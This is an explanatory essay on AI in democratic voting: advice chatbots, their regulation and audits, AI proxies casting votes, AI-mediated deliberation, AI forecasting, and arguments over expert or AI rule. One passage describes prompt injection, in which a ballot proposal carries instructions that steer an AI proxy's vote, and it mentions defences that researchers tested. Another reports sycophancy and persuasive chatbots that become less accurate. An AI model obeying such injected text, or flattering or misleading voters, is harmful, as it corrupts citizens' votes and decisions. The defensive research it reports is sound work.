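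Logistics data can't help anyone choose between candidates. VoteMate, the nonprofit assistant that Stanford's researchers plan to test, therefore combines Democracy Works' data for the voter's own ballot with Ballotpedia, Congress.gov and other nonpartisan sources, according to Stanford Impact Labs. This keeps out party newspapers and pages that campaigns write for chatbots. The evidence for this approach is indirect, because the encouraging 2024 trial tested an earlier guide that used only Ballotpedia's data. A closed collection also has gaps. If Ballotpedia has only two lines on a candidate for the water board, VoteMate can't add much, and it should tell the voter so instead of generating plausible filler.

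CivicChats addresses a different failure, sycophancy. Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built it for ballot measures and describe it in cichicago's *CivicChats*. One mode answers questions about a measure without favouring a side, another argues against whatever position the user takes, and a third asks what values lie behind the user's reaction and what would change their mind. Users can record a yes, a no or undecided, and revise it as they go. By default, the system has vetted information from Ballotpedia and can search the web.

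This comes close to what Alexander's critic wanted, because the voter has to do the weighing. It also helps people without settled priorities, which a matching tool can't do. But the arguing mode is designed to persuade, and the chatbots in earlier experiments often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. If it argues equally hard against supporters and opponents of a measure, the effects may cancel out in the result, but some people could still change their vote because of a false claim.

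The researchers have a second AI model check whole conversations for even-handedness, suitable challenge and sycophancy. They admit that behaviour they produce through prompts is often fragile. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* reports that a study is under way to compare the three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. It will assess how well people understand a measure, how confident they are and how well they justify their position, then test them again a month later. So far there is evidence that CivicChats can behave as its designers intended, but not that it helps voters reason better.

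The last design is based on citizen panels. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small group of voters hears evidence on a ballot measure, discusses it and writes a short statement for other voters. *Designing a personal voting guide* (2025) cites evidence that voters can use such a panel as a trusted source, but a panel takes planning and money. The paper proposes an online process that would produce the same kind of key findings and arguments for and against without convening a panel, and would extend the method to candidates and parties. Each voter could then adjust the resulting Personal Voting Guide to their values, the sources they trust and how much detail they want.

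This design addresses who decides which issues and arguments count, a choice the other designs leave to a company, a charity or a research team. It is only a proposal, though, and Oregon's results may not carry over. One reason to trust the panel is that ordinary people met in person and questioned both sides, whereas a looser online process might attract mainly activists. Letting voters pick the sources they trust could also bring back the slant that the shared findings were meant to remove.

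### What the law covers

European law comes closest to regulating voting advice directly. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists as high-risk any AI system intended to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. It exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. These duties do not include political neutrality, although a provider would find it hard to ignore slant when assessing risks.

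Whether ChatGPT or Claude falls into this category depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider says in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general chatbot whose maker promises to help people reach their own conclusions is therefore probably outside the category, even if millions of people ask it how to vote. A chatbot built to give voting advice is more likely to be in it, though its makers could argue that informing voters isn't the same as influencing them.

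Perversely, a small nonprofit that turns a general model into a voting advisor may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties, while the company whose ordinary chatbot advises far more voters takes on none of them. A traditional VAA may not have these duties either, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Act does require the makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which can include harm to democratic processes, but that duty concerns the model as a whole and sets no standard for an answer about a local candidate.

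The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for election systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so they will come too late for France's presidential election in spring 2027. The EU's separate rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. They require labels that identify who paid for an advertisement, and they limit the use of personal data to target it. An unpaid answer to a voter's question is unlikely to count as an advertisement, but a campaign that paid a company to feature its candidate in such answers would probably have to comply.

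The United States has no federal law that sets standards for chatbots' answers about elections. OpenAI supports two Senate bills. S. 1213 would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and S. 2346 would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices. Bernard points out that neither appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce the content. Neither bill would address a chatbot's wrong answer about a voting record if no one intended to deceive.

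President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order applies only to government purchases, but it gives companies a commercial reason to avoid accusations of bias. Many states have laws on political deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. State laws against misleading people about when or where to vote usually require intent, so a chatbot's accidental error about a deadline would be hard to punish.

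A law requiring chatbots to be neutral would also face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Courts haven't settled how far that protects AI output. Disclosure rules, such as requiring companies to publish election instructions or give auditors access, would probably be easier to defend than rules about what a balanced answer contains. They also wouldn't let the party in power define balance.

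### What an outside audit needs

Disclosure is only useful if somebody checks it, and Princeton's two audits are the best model so far. They used real accounts, so the answers can reveal what a person has told the chatbot before, a privacy problem that API tests don't have. According to the CITP Blog, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software then removed other sensitive details.

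Repeated runs are just as important. On local election news, an answer with memory and one without it differed in slant by at least a point 38% of the time, but two answers with the same memory setting also differed by that much 24% of the time. An auditor who ran each version only once might have attributed the whole difference to memory.

Rare behaviour takes even more runs to find. If every answer had an independent 5.5% chance of naming a candidate, the rate for ChatGPT after the election, an auditor who asked 20 times would see no recommendation at all in about a third of attempts:

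0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.32

It would take 53 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

An audit also has to state its baseline. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that voting advice moved from 0.60 to 0.76 points away from neutral, as rated by two AI judges. Here "neutral" means favouring neither party, so if one candidate has the more detailed childcare plan, a fair answer to a parent might score away from zero.

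The same audit shows why testing should continue after election day. When the researchers repeated a set of news questions, the slant of the answers hardly changed (−0.93 and −0.92 points), so it is less likely that the judges had simply become stricter about everything. The effect of memory appeared again, at 0.16 standard deviations compared with 0.12 before the vote. The pull towards the user's own party was weaker the second time, at 0.08, and could have been chance. These results are preliminary.

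Products can also change in the middle of a study. While States United's researchers were still collecting data, around February 2, 2026, Google's AI began answering many election questions with a bare list of links. Its earlier summaries had averaged about 225 words and mentioned an official state site 56% of the time. The new answers contained nine words and never mentioned an official state site. The researchers wanted to compare an anonymous browser with an account that had a history of reading claims of election fraud, but they collected all 79 of the account's answers after the change, so they couldn't separate the effect of the account from that of the new format. Collecting answers from the browser and the account on the same days would have avoided this.

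The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its answer mentioned making AI search more profitable. That is weak evidence of Google's motives, since a model has no special knowledge of its maker's business decisions. Only Google can give the real reason and the dates of such changes.

Future audits should also look beyond Senate races and single questions, to judicial races, ballot measures and conversations of several messages.

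### What a voter can do

A voter can't audit a chatbot, but she can protect herself against its more common failures by taking deadlines and polling places from her state's official election site. Looking up a date takes a minute, and a missed deadline can't be fixed afterwards. States United found errors in 7% to 8% of chatbot answers in the autumn of 2025 and none a few months later, but Innovating for the Public Good still found wrong deadlines in October 2026.

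It also helps to give the chatbot an official sample ballot, as Mia Taylor did with a photograph of hers, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the list of candidates. When States United's researchers asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates in 89% of its answers. Candidates were still entering some of those races, particularly in Arizona, so lists should be more complete by November.

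The voter should then state her priorities and ask about every candidate in the same words. A question that repeats an opponent's accusation may lead the chatbot to worse sources. Turning memory off removes a slight bias towards her own party, but she will then have to mention anything relevant herself, such as that she rents her home.

A voter should open the links behind any claim that would change her vote. States United cites research for The New York Times in which Google's AI summaries linked to pages that didn't support them, at rates of 37% to 56% depending on the model. The research used general questions rather than election questions, but this failure is easy to check for, and a long list of links can look like proof to someone who doesn't open them.

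It also makes sense for a voter to ask for the best case against the recommended candidate, though there is still little evidence that this improves decisions. Asking a second chatbot is sensible too, as long as she treats disagreement as a reason to look further and doesn't read too much into agreement.

Election forecasts are the least trustworthy part of a chatbot's advice. Innovating for the Public Good found that all the chatbots it tested commonly cited betting markets when asked who was winning. A voter who drops her favourite candidate because of a chatbot's forecast that he can't win may be relying on betting odds, when she could look up the polls herself.

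## Should an AI system vote on a citizen's behalf?

These precautions assume that the voter reads the advice and then marks the ballot herself. An AI proxy would vote in her name. In December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called this science fiction in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*. Researchers have since tested the part that language models can already attempt, predicting how a person would vote.

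### What a ballot leaves out

Schneier developed his argument with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. They compare a ballot to a restaurant menu. A diner may have detailed tastes, but she has to pick from a few dozen dishes because the chef can't discuss dinner with every customer. A ballot is a very "lossy" channel, the engineering term for one that loses information in transmission. A Texan may want lower taxes, better schools and a cleaner coast, and care about schools far more than the rest, but a vote for governor records only the choice of candidate.

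An AI advisor can help a voter choose among the options on a ballot, but it can't let her express more than the ballot allows. Tantum Collins therefore distinguishes AI as an advisor from AI as a representative in *Democracy on Mars 3*. A representative would carry a voter's detailed views into lawmaking itself, so she would no longer depend on whoever decides what appears on the ballot.

The proposals differ in how much decision-making they would hand over to AI. Schneier imagines a phone that uses its owner's views to vote continually on issues large and small. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, begins with ballot measures, which are usually yes-or-no questions. A popular idea that fails because of clumsy wording may wait years for another vote. Proxies could vote more often, on hundreds of measures with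 more than two options each. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and pass laws in one huge legislature.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each legislative proposal and votes on it. Each citizen would decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. Lavi calls this a return to direct democracy.

César Hidalgo proposed something similar in 2018 under the name augmented democracy. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, places it between representative and direct democracy. Parties bundle many policies, which spares citizens the work of judging each one but forces them to accept the whole bundle. Software that did some of the judging could make it practical to vote on the policies separately.

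### How it would work

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed design, in which AI proxies would vote for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers normally cast these votes. An investor might support climate proposals in general but make an exception for the industry she works in, a preference that no standard voting policy would capture.

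An AI proxy first has to learn the citizen's views. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking about her background, her positions on issues likely to come up and her reasons for them, then updating the answers regularly. Long interviews produce better predictions, but they use up the time a proxy is supposed to save.

It then predicts her vote on each proposal. Developers can give a general model her answers along with the proposal, or train a model further on her past choices. Either way, the result is a probability, such as a 55% chance that she would vote yes.

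How probabilities are turned into votes could decide the outcome. Suppose three investors hold equal stakes, and their proxies estimate the chance that each would vote yes at 55%, 55% and 10%. Yes wins by two to one if the fund rounds each prediction to a vote, but no wins if it averages the same probabilities, because average support is only 40%.

Finally, the proxy tells the investor how it voted and why, and she can correct it. According to the AI Frontiers excerpt, a proxy needn't consult its owner when her past behaviour makes her position clear, but should ask her when it is unsure, as often as she wants to be asked.

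The value of an AI proxy depends on whether it can identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Suppose it votes on 200 decisions a year for a citizen and predicts her choice correctly 85% of the time. It would then cast 30 votes she would have opposed. If it left the 60 least certain decisions to her and predicted 95% of the rest correctly, it would cast only 7 wrong votes. If it couldn't identify the uncertain predictions, she would have to check all 200 to catch the errors.

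### How well can a model predict a vote?

Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors, including Hidalgo, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election to test the central promise of augmented democracy, that AI can predict people's policy choices. Volunteers had compared random pairs drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models predicted better than a rule that assumed people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side. They had evidently learned some preferences that cross party lines, as a useful proxy would need to.

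A much larger test, *Generative AI voting* by Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), created more than 50,000 AI voters for 363 elections. The researchers gave language models profiles of real people, asked how each person would vote, and compared the answers with the people's own choices. The six models ranged from GPT-3, released in 2020, to DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025.

In two-party US presidential contests, the AI voters' choices matched the real ones 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents voted in 2023 on which local projects to fund, agreement was 28% in a survey with hypothetical projects and under 6% in the actual vote. Some drop was inevitable because a long ballot gives a model more ways to be wrong, but this one is severe. It also weakens the case for AI proxies, which are supposed to make detailed ballots practical.

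The models weren't consistent with themselves either. People's choices matched 97.1% of the time across different ballot formats, such as approving projects or giving them points, while GPT-4o Mini's matched 74.3% of the time. A proxy like this could change its owner's vote because officials had switched to a different ballot format.

Newer models don't clearly predict people's votes better than older ones. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older, smaller Llama 3.1 8B the profiles of thousands of Americans who had voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020. The profiles listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, Claude predicted 84.8% of votes correctly and Llama 85.8%. The similar results suggest that accuracy is limited mainly by what a short profile leaves out, and that a more capable model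 won't do better without more information about the voter.

The errors also fell unevenly. This table compares the Democratic share that Claude predicted for several groups in 2020 with the share that the same people had reported:

| Group | Claude's error in the Democratic share |
|---|---|
| Men | 10.6 points too low |
| Women | 3.5 points too high |
| People with no more than a high school education | 10.8 points too low |
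| White voters | 4.1 points too low |
| Black voters | Within 1 point |
| Native American voters | 13.5 points too high |

The Native American figure comes from only 89 people, but the errors for gender and education appeared in all three elections. Claude correctly predicted that men lean more Republican than women, but it made the difference about three times too large. When given only a person's gender, it assigned all men to one party and all women to the other. Its error for the whole electorate was 3.1 points, which would shift the margin between two candidates by about 6 points.

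Simple remedies did not reliably reduce the errors. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of people, including many it got wrong, so repeating the question can't identify a proxy's unreliable predictions. Telling Claude not to under-represent a voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its error for Native Americans in 2020. Removing gender from the profiles cut its largest gender error by 42%, and removing education cut its largest education error by 64%. But removing race made the predicted Democratic share among Black voters 18.5 points too low, so developers can't make a proxy fair simply by deleting every sensitive fact.

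More personal data should reduce a proxy's bias, as it did in research cited by Fulay and colleagues. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested AI copies built from extensive data on each person and still found differences in accuracy between groups. The copies tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views. A proxy may therefore work least well for people with unusual combinations of opinions, who also have the most to gain from not having to accept one party's whole set of positions.

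### Standing in for people who stay home

Majumdar and colleagues' most encouraging result concerns how officials count the votes. In participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend public money, the usual method funds the most popular project first, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that voter supports.

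Suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend. Sixty want a $90,000 sports hall and 40 want a $30,000 playground. Under the usual method, the hall is built and too little money is left for the playground. Under equal shares, each resident controls $1,000, so the playground's supporters can pay for it with their combined $40,000, but the hall's supporters have only $60,000, which isn't enough.

The AI voters' winning projects matched the human voters' much more closely under equal shares and another proportional method than under the usual method. Proportional methods often fund more projects, which makes overlap more likely, but most of the advantage remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. One plausible reason is that a few mispredicted votes can drop a large project from the top of the usual list, which greatly affects the rest of the budget.

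The researchers then removed people who resembled likely abstainers and put AI voters in their place. This brought the result closer to the one when everybody voted, especially under proportional counting. Replacing people at random helped less.

However, the people treated as abstainers had answered surveys and voted. The researchers chose them for their weak digital skills, little political engagement or low trust in institutions. People who really stay home may be harder to predict, partly because they leave no choices to learn from. Proportional counting is a good idea if a town uses proxies, but it can't make inaccurate proxies represent individual residents.

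### Is a prediction enough?

A pollster who could predict our Texan's vote perfectly would still have no right to cast it, because a vote also expresses her decision to support something and take some responsibility for it. Lavi answers that a proxy is like a lawyer, whom a client authorises to act for her. That comparison works well for people who choose a proxy, understand roughly what it will do and can dismiss it, but it doesn't justify casting votes for everyone who stays home. Some people abstain because they distrust the institutions holding the vote, and a system that voted for them anyway would override one of the few political choices they had made.

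Another objection is that people form views by having to decide. The AI Frontiers excerpt traces this objection to Aristotle and warns that a proxy may be looking for preferences that don't exist yet, because people develop them through education, discussion and debate. If owners adopt their proxy's guesses about their opinions, the guesses may become true only because the proxy made them. Supporters of proxies can reply that nobody forms a view on most of what governments do, and that people already leave those decisions to institutions. The reply works well for licensing water pumps but badly for abortion or policing, where public argument is part of how people decide.

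The hardest case is one where the AI correctly predicts how the citizen would vote. Our Texan's city, for example, might vote on closing a homeless shelter on her street. She has complained about the noise for months, so her proxy votes to close it, as she would have done that day. A week later she meets a man who used to sleep there and wishes the vote had gone the other way. If she had gone to the public hearing, she would have met him before the vote and changed her mind.

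By the usual test, the proxy made no mistake. It could aim instead for the vote she would cast after learning more, which Fulay and colleagues suggest as a long-term goal for shareholders. They connect it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition, or what a person would choose if she were better informed and more rational. But then the proxy would have to vote against what she currently wants, and nobody could check whether it was right, because she never did the thinking it predicted. It would also have to choose which of her possible later views to follow, because at the same hearing she might have met a neighbour who had been attacked outside the shelter, and become surer that it should close.

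She could have made the same mistake in a voting booth, so her regret alone doesn't show that proxies are worse. But voting herself gives her an occasion to stop and think, which the proxy is meant to spare her. The proxy should therefore delay the vote and tell her what might change her mind. Fulay and colleagues similarly suggest showing investors the conclusions they might reach and letting them consider these for themselves. This would prevent some of the votes she would regret, but in those cases the proxy is acting as an advisor again. Whether she should follow an advisor wiser than she is is a separate question.

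### Would people stop paying attention?

An AI proxy that votes well gives its owner less reason to follow politics, but an owner who doesn't follow politics can't tell when the proxy starts voting badly. Fulay and colleagues take this danger seriously but argue that shareholders aren't very engaged to begin with. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did. A proxy that explained its votes and pointed out the proposals an investor cared about might get more people involved.

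This makes shareholder voting a sensible place for a trial, though Fulay and colleagues haven't run one yet. The results would apply only partly to public elections. Far more than 2% of citizens vote, so a proxy could discourage many people who now take part. Citizens also have equal votes, while shareholders' votes count in proportion to how much they have invested, and an investor who dislikes the outcome can sell more easily than a citizen can leave the country.

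In another trial, AI models of stakeholders voted on how to allocate food. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues call the trial successful in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* They see a possible future in which AI agents hold an "election" for every decision, but they call the use of proxies in high-stakes settings controversial. A food programme can limit the questions its proxies vote on and let staff reverse a bad choice, but a national legislature of proxies would constantly face new kinds of questions, and its mistakes would become law.

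### Who really controls the vote

Fulay and colleagues describe AI representatives as incorruptible, and nobody can bribe one with a job. But its supplier may have its own interests, and an update could change millions of votes without any voter changing their mind. If many people used the same model, one error would affect them all at once. Fulay and colleagues also warn of manipulation and capture, and call for systems that outsiders can audit.

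Attackers might be able to manipulate a proxy without access to its supplier. A proxy has to read the proposals it votes on, so somebody could write one that contains instructions to the model, which is known as prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British experiment to simulate how such instructions can amplify or suppress opinions when a language model combines people's views. Their effect varied with the balance of opinion and the style of argument. He also tested defences, including a detector and further training, to make models more resistant.

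Selling votes could also become easier. A secret ballot makes bribery risky for the buyer because a voter can take the money and vote as she likes. A proxy that reports each vote to her gives her proof of how it voted, which she can show to a buyer, an employer or a controlling partner. Without a report, she can't check the proxy, so the proposals would have to reconcile ballot secrecy with her ability to check her vote.

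Lavi responds to privacy concerns by arguing that armies and banks manage to protect digital secrets, and that people now care less about keeping their politics private. But a bank can trace a fraudulent payment because it knows whose account it came from, while an election has to hide who cast each vote. And voters who post their opinions online may still need to keep their vote secret from someone at home. Collins is sympathetic to frequent voting but thinks internet voting is almost certainly unwise with current technology.

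Lavi thinks the most serious problem is political. Leaders would need enough power to introduce the system and would then have to give that power up. Lavi admits that this makes the idea almost paradoxical, but argues that it is worth developing because a model that nobody develops has no chance. That may justify research, but a government would still not know when the system was safe to use.

### Helping people decide together

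AI can also bring more of people's views into politics without voting on their behalf. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free and rational discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

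In a typical session, five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short opinion in private. The system, which ran on versions of the language model Chinchilla, drafted statements that the whole group might accept. The participants ranked these drafts and criticised the winner. The system then wrote revised versions of it. The participants ranked those and chose between the best revision and the original winner. The round took about 15 minutes.

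The system contains something close to a proxy for each participant. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, one model might write 32 possible statements, while another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the winner or a few of the leading drafts. But the predictions only decide what people see next. Participants then rank statements themselves, and their criticisms shape the next version.

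Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, where one member of each group served as the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

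People preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. In a further experiment, they ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that ignored them, which showed that they didn't prefer the revised statement just because they saw it later.

Groups also became less divided after discussions through the machine, but not when people simply exchanged opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group that split 80% to 20% scored 60 points. The result held in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected Britain's population.

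More agreement isn't always an improvement, because a minority may give way even when it is right. Support for the majority's position grew, but the machine's first statements gave minority views weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its statements after the criticisms gave those views more weight than that. Independent judges saw no clear difference in how well human and machine statements included the minority.

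The machine also leaves out much of what happens when people meet, because participants wrote to it in private and never had to face one another. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, which matter even if software writes better summaries. In the shelter vote, our Texan might have read in a balanced group statement that some residents had nowhere else to go, but she changed her mind because she met one of them.

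In a group of five, everyone can read the statement and reject it, but with a million participants the result would depend far more on the predicted rankings, because few people would have time to read and correct many drafts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people from underrepresented groups and those who struggle to put their views into words. A larger Habermas Machine could therefore have the same uneven errors as the proxies, unless enough people keep ranking the statements themselves.

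## What would citizens still decide if advisors knew more than they did?

A citizen who keeps her vote and only asks AI for advice may still hand over the decision if the advice is good enough. Suppose AI systems could predict the effects of a new tax or a sentencing law better than any voter or human expert. She would usually get worse results by her own standards if she ignored their advice, but she would hardly be deciding anything if she always followed it.

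No such advisor exists yet. How close AI is to becoming one depends largely on how well it forecasts, because advising on a policy means predicting what will happen with and without it.

### How well AI systems forecast

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

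The people he beat weren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus, which runs the cup, makes a stricter comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots don't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus reports the results up to spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest round.

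| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the eventual outcome a 73% chance and a 60% chance, and one point is the difference between 60.6% and 60%. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

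Another test compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, states its conclusion in its title. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since estimated how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the institute concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The evidence supports the claim that AI roughly matches the best human forecasters on short-range questions, but not yet that it surpasses them.

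Price may matter more to voters than a small difference in accuracy, since they are unlikely to pay thousands of dollars for a forecast about a school bond. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Why policies are harder to predict

Most forecasting tournament questions ask whether something will happen. A voter considering a carbon tax needs to know what will happen if it passes and if it fails. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before he wrote, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these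 questions.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an advisor correctly predicts that emissions will fall by 12% in states that pass a carbon tax and by 7% in the others. The tax may have no effect, because the states that pass it may be the ones where coal plants were already closing. To isolate the tax's effect, a forecaster has to compare futures that differ only in whether it passes. Ten other yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations to consider, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar.

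Nobody has shown how well this works, and it is hard to check because only one of the two futures happens. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Success there would show that an AI system can tell cause from coincidence in a world with fixed rules, but real governments face courts, lobbyists and voters who change their behaviour once a law passes.

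Many policies also take decades to work, but the Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously. Both AI and human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which would affect almost any policy adopted after AGI.

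Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. Its author suspects that using forecasts in decisions will be harder than producing them. But philosophers have long asked what would follow if somebody did know best, and their arguments don't depend on how soon AI reaches that point.

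### Two defences of democracy

Some people defend democracy because it tends to produce good decisions. Voters know which roads flood and whether the clinic answers its phone. Public argument exposes mistakes, and elections remove governments that fail. On this view, a method that produced better decisions would be a reason to give up voting.

Others defend democracy because it treats people as equals with authority over their common life. Laws bind everyone, including those who think them wrong. Giving each person one vote settles the disagreement without treating anyone's judgement as worth less than another's. This would be a reason to keep elections even if a wise council made somewhat better laws.

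Advisors that knew more than voters would undermine the claim that voters are good judges of what policies do, but democracies could still decide well because voters could use the advisors too. An electorate with excellent advice might decide better than today's electorates, and better than a ruler who had the same advice but no need to ask how people live. Voters could also still remove a government that had followed bad advice, though this would protect them less if the next government consulted the same system.

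The equality argument for democracy doesn't depend on people knowing equal amounts. A hydrologist and a bus driver each have one vote on a reservoir, and the existence of a system that knows more than both is no reason to change that. But equal votes could lose much of their point if everyone copies the same advisor, because people would still be equal but would no longer exercise much authority. The argument therefore works only if citizens' own judgement makes a difference somewhere.

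### Rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that equal votes can wrong the people who have to live with the result. He compares an electorate to a jury. If jurors ignore the evidence and convict a man because they dislike him, he has a complaint even if every juror had an equal vote. Like a verdict, an election can take away people's freedom or their lives. Brennan concludes that people have a right to have decisions this serious made competently by competent bodies, and that ignorant electorates violate this right.

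He therefore wants to compare democracy with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, and use whichever works better in practice. Epistocracy might mean extra votes for people who pass a test, or an expert council with a veto. In one version, everyone states a preference and takes a political knowledge quiz, and statisticians estimate what the same public would want if it were fully informed.

David Estlund answered the general argument for expert rule in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He splits it into the claims that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better which these are, and that those people should therefore rule. He is willing to grant the first two but not the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian at a restaurant knows what everyone at the table should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to order for them.

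Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people subject to it could accept. They could reasonably reject any proposed class of experts, because the experts might share biases that nobody has identified. If university graduates got extra votes, for instance, officials could adjust for differences in income and race, but not for a bias they didn't know about.

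Brennan replies that he is claiming that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule, and that a majority rules the minority just as surely as experts would. This is a strong reply, because the people who lose a vote never agreed to obey ignorant neighbours. Estlund also thinks a legitimate procedure has to be competent enough to do better than choosing at random, but he thinks democracy can do so without ranking citizens in ways they could reasonably reject. They still disagree about how many worse decisions people should accept to avoid such a ranking. The answer depends partly on whether anyone could design a knowledge test that the party in power wouldn't rewrite.

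The philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to "algocracy", or government that relies on algorithms, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He worries that a system could make better decisions and still lack legitimacy if the people affected couldn't take part in its reasoning or understand it.

*Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) describes how AI could come to rule without anyone winning the philosophical argument that it should. If AGI were better than most people at writing, applying and enforcing rules, then schools, workplaces and government agencies would have a reason to use it for those tasks. Each of these choices might be sensible, but together they could leave people governing very little.

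Some people who build AI already expect this. One told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI once superintelligence arrives. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many in San Francisco consider this one of the better outcomes. Believing that AI rule is inevitable doesn't justify it, so Estlund's question would still need an answer.

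Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this attitude the silent consensus. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not necessarily the company's, describes hypothetical firms whose managers hand control to AI because human involvement only slows them down. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued in the lecture behind the essay that people should stay in charge because they built society and civilisation. The article's author agrees with the conclusion but finds no account of what human control would be good for. Having built something is also, by itself, a weak reason to go on running it. Estlund's argument seems stronger because it puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to rule.

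### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose their society's aims and leave the means largely to politicians, officials and experts. This would let a society use superior knowledge without giving up democratic authority. A voter would need views on how much clean air, safety or economic growth matters, but wouldn't have to understand electricity markets. AI advisors seem to fit this division well, since they could take over the technical work without choosing the aims.

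For many decisions, citizens can choose the goal and leave the means to experts, though this is less simple for a carbon tax than for a bridge. If citizens want a bridge that carries 20,000 cars a day and lasts a century, few will mind which grade of steel the engineers choose.

Suppose citizens vote to cut emissions as cheaply as possible, and an advisor correctly recommends a tax of $50 per tonne. One household earns $30,000 a year and causes 12 tonnes of emissions, so it pays $600. Another earns $200,000, causes 30 tonnes and pays $1,500. The government now has $2,100 to return to them.

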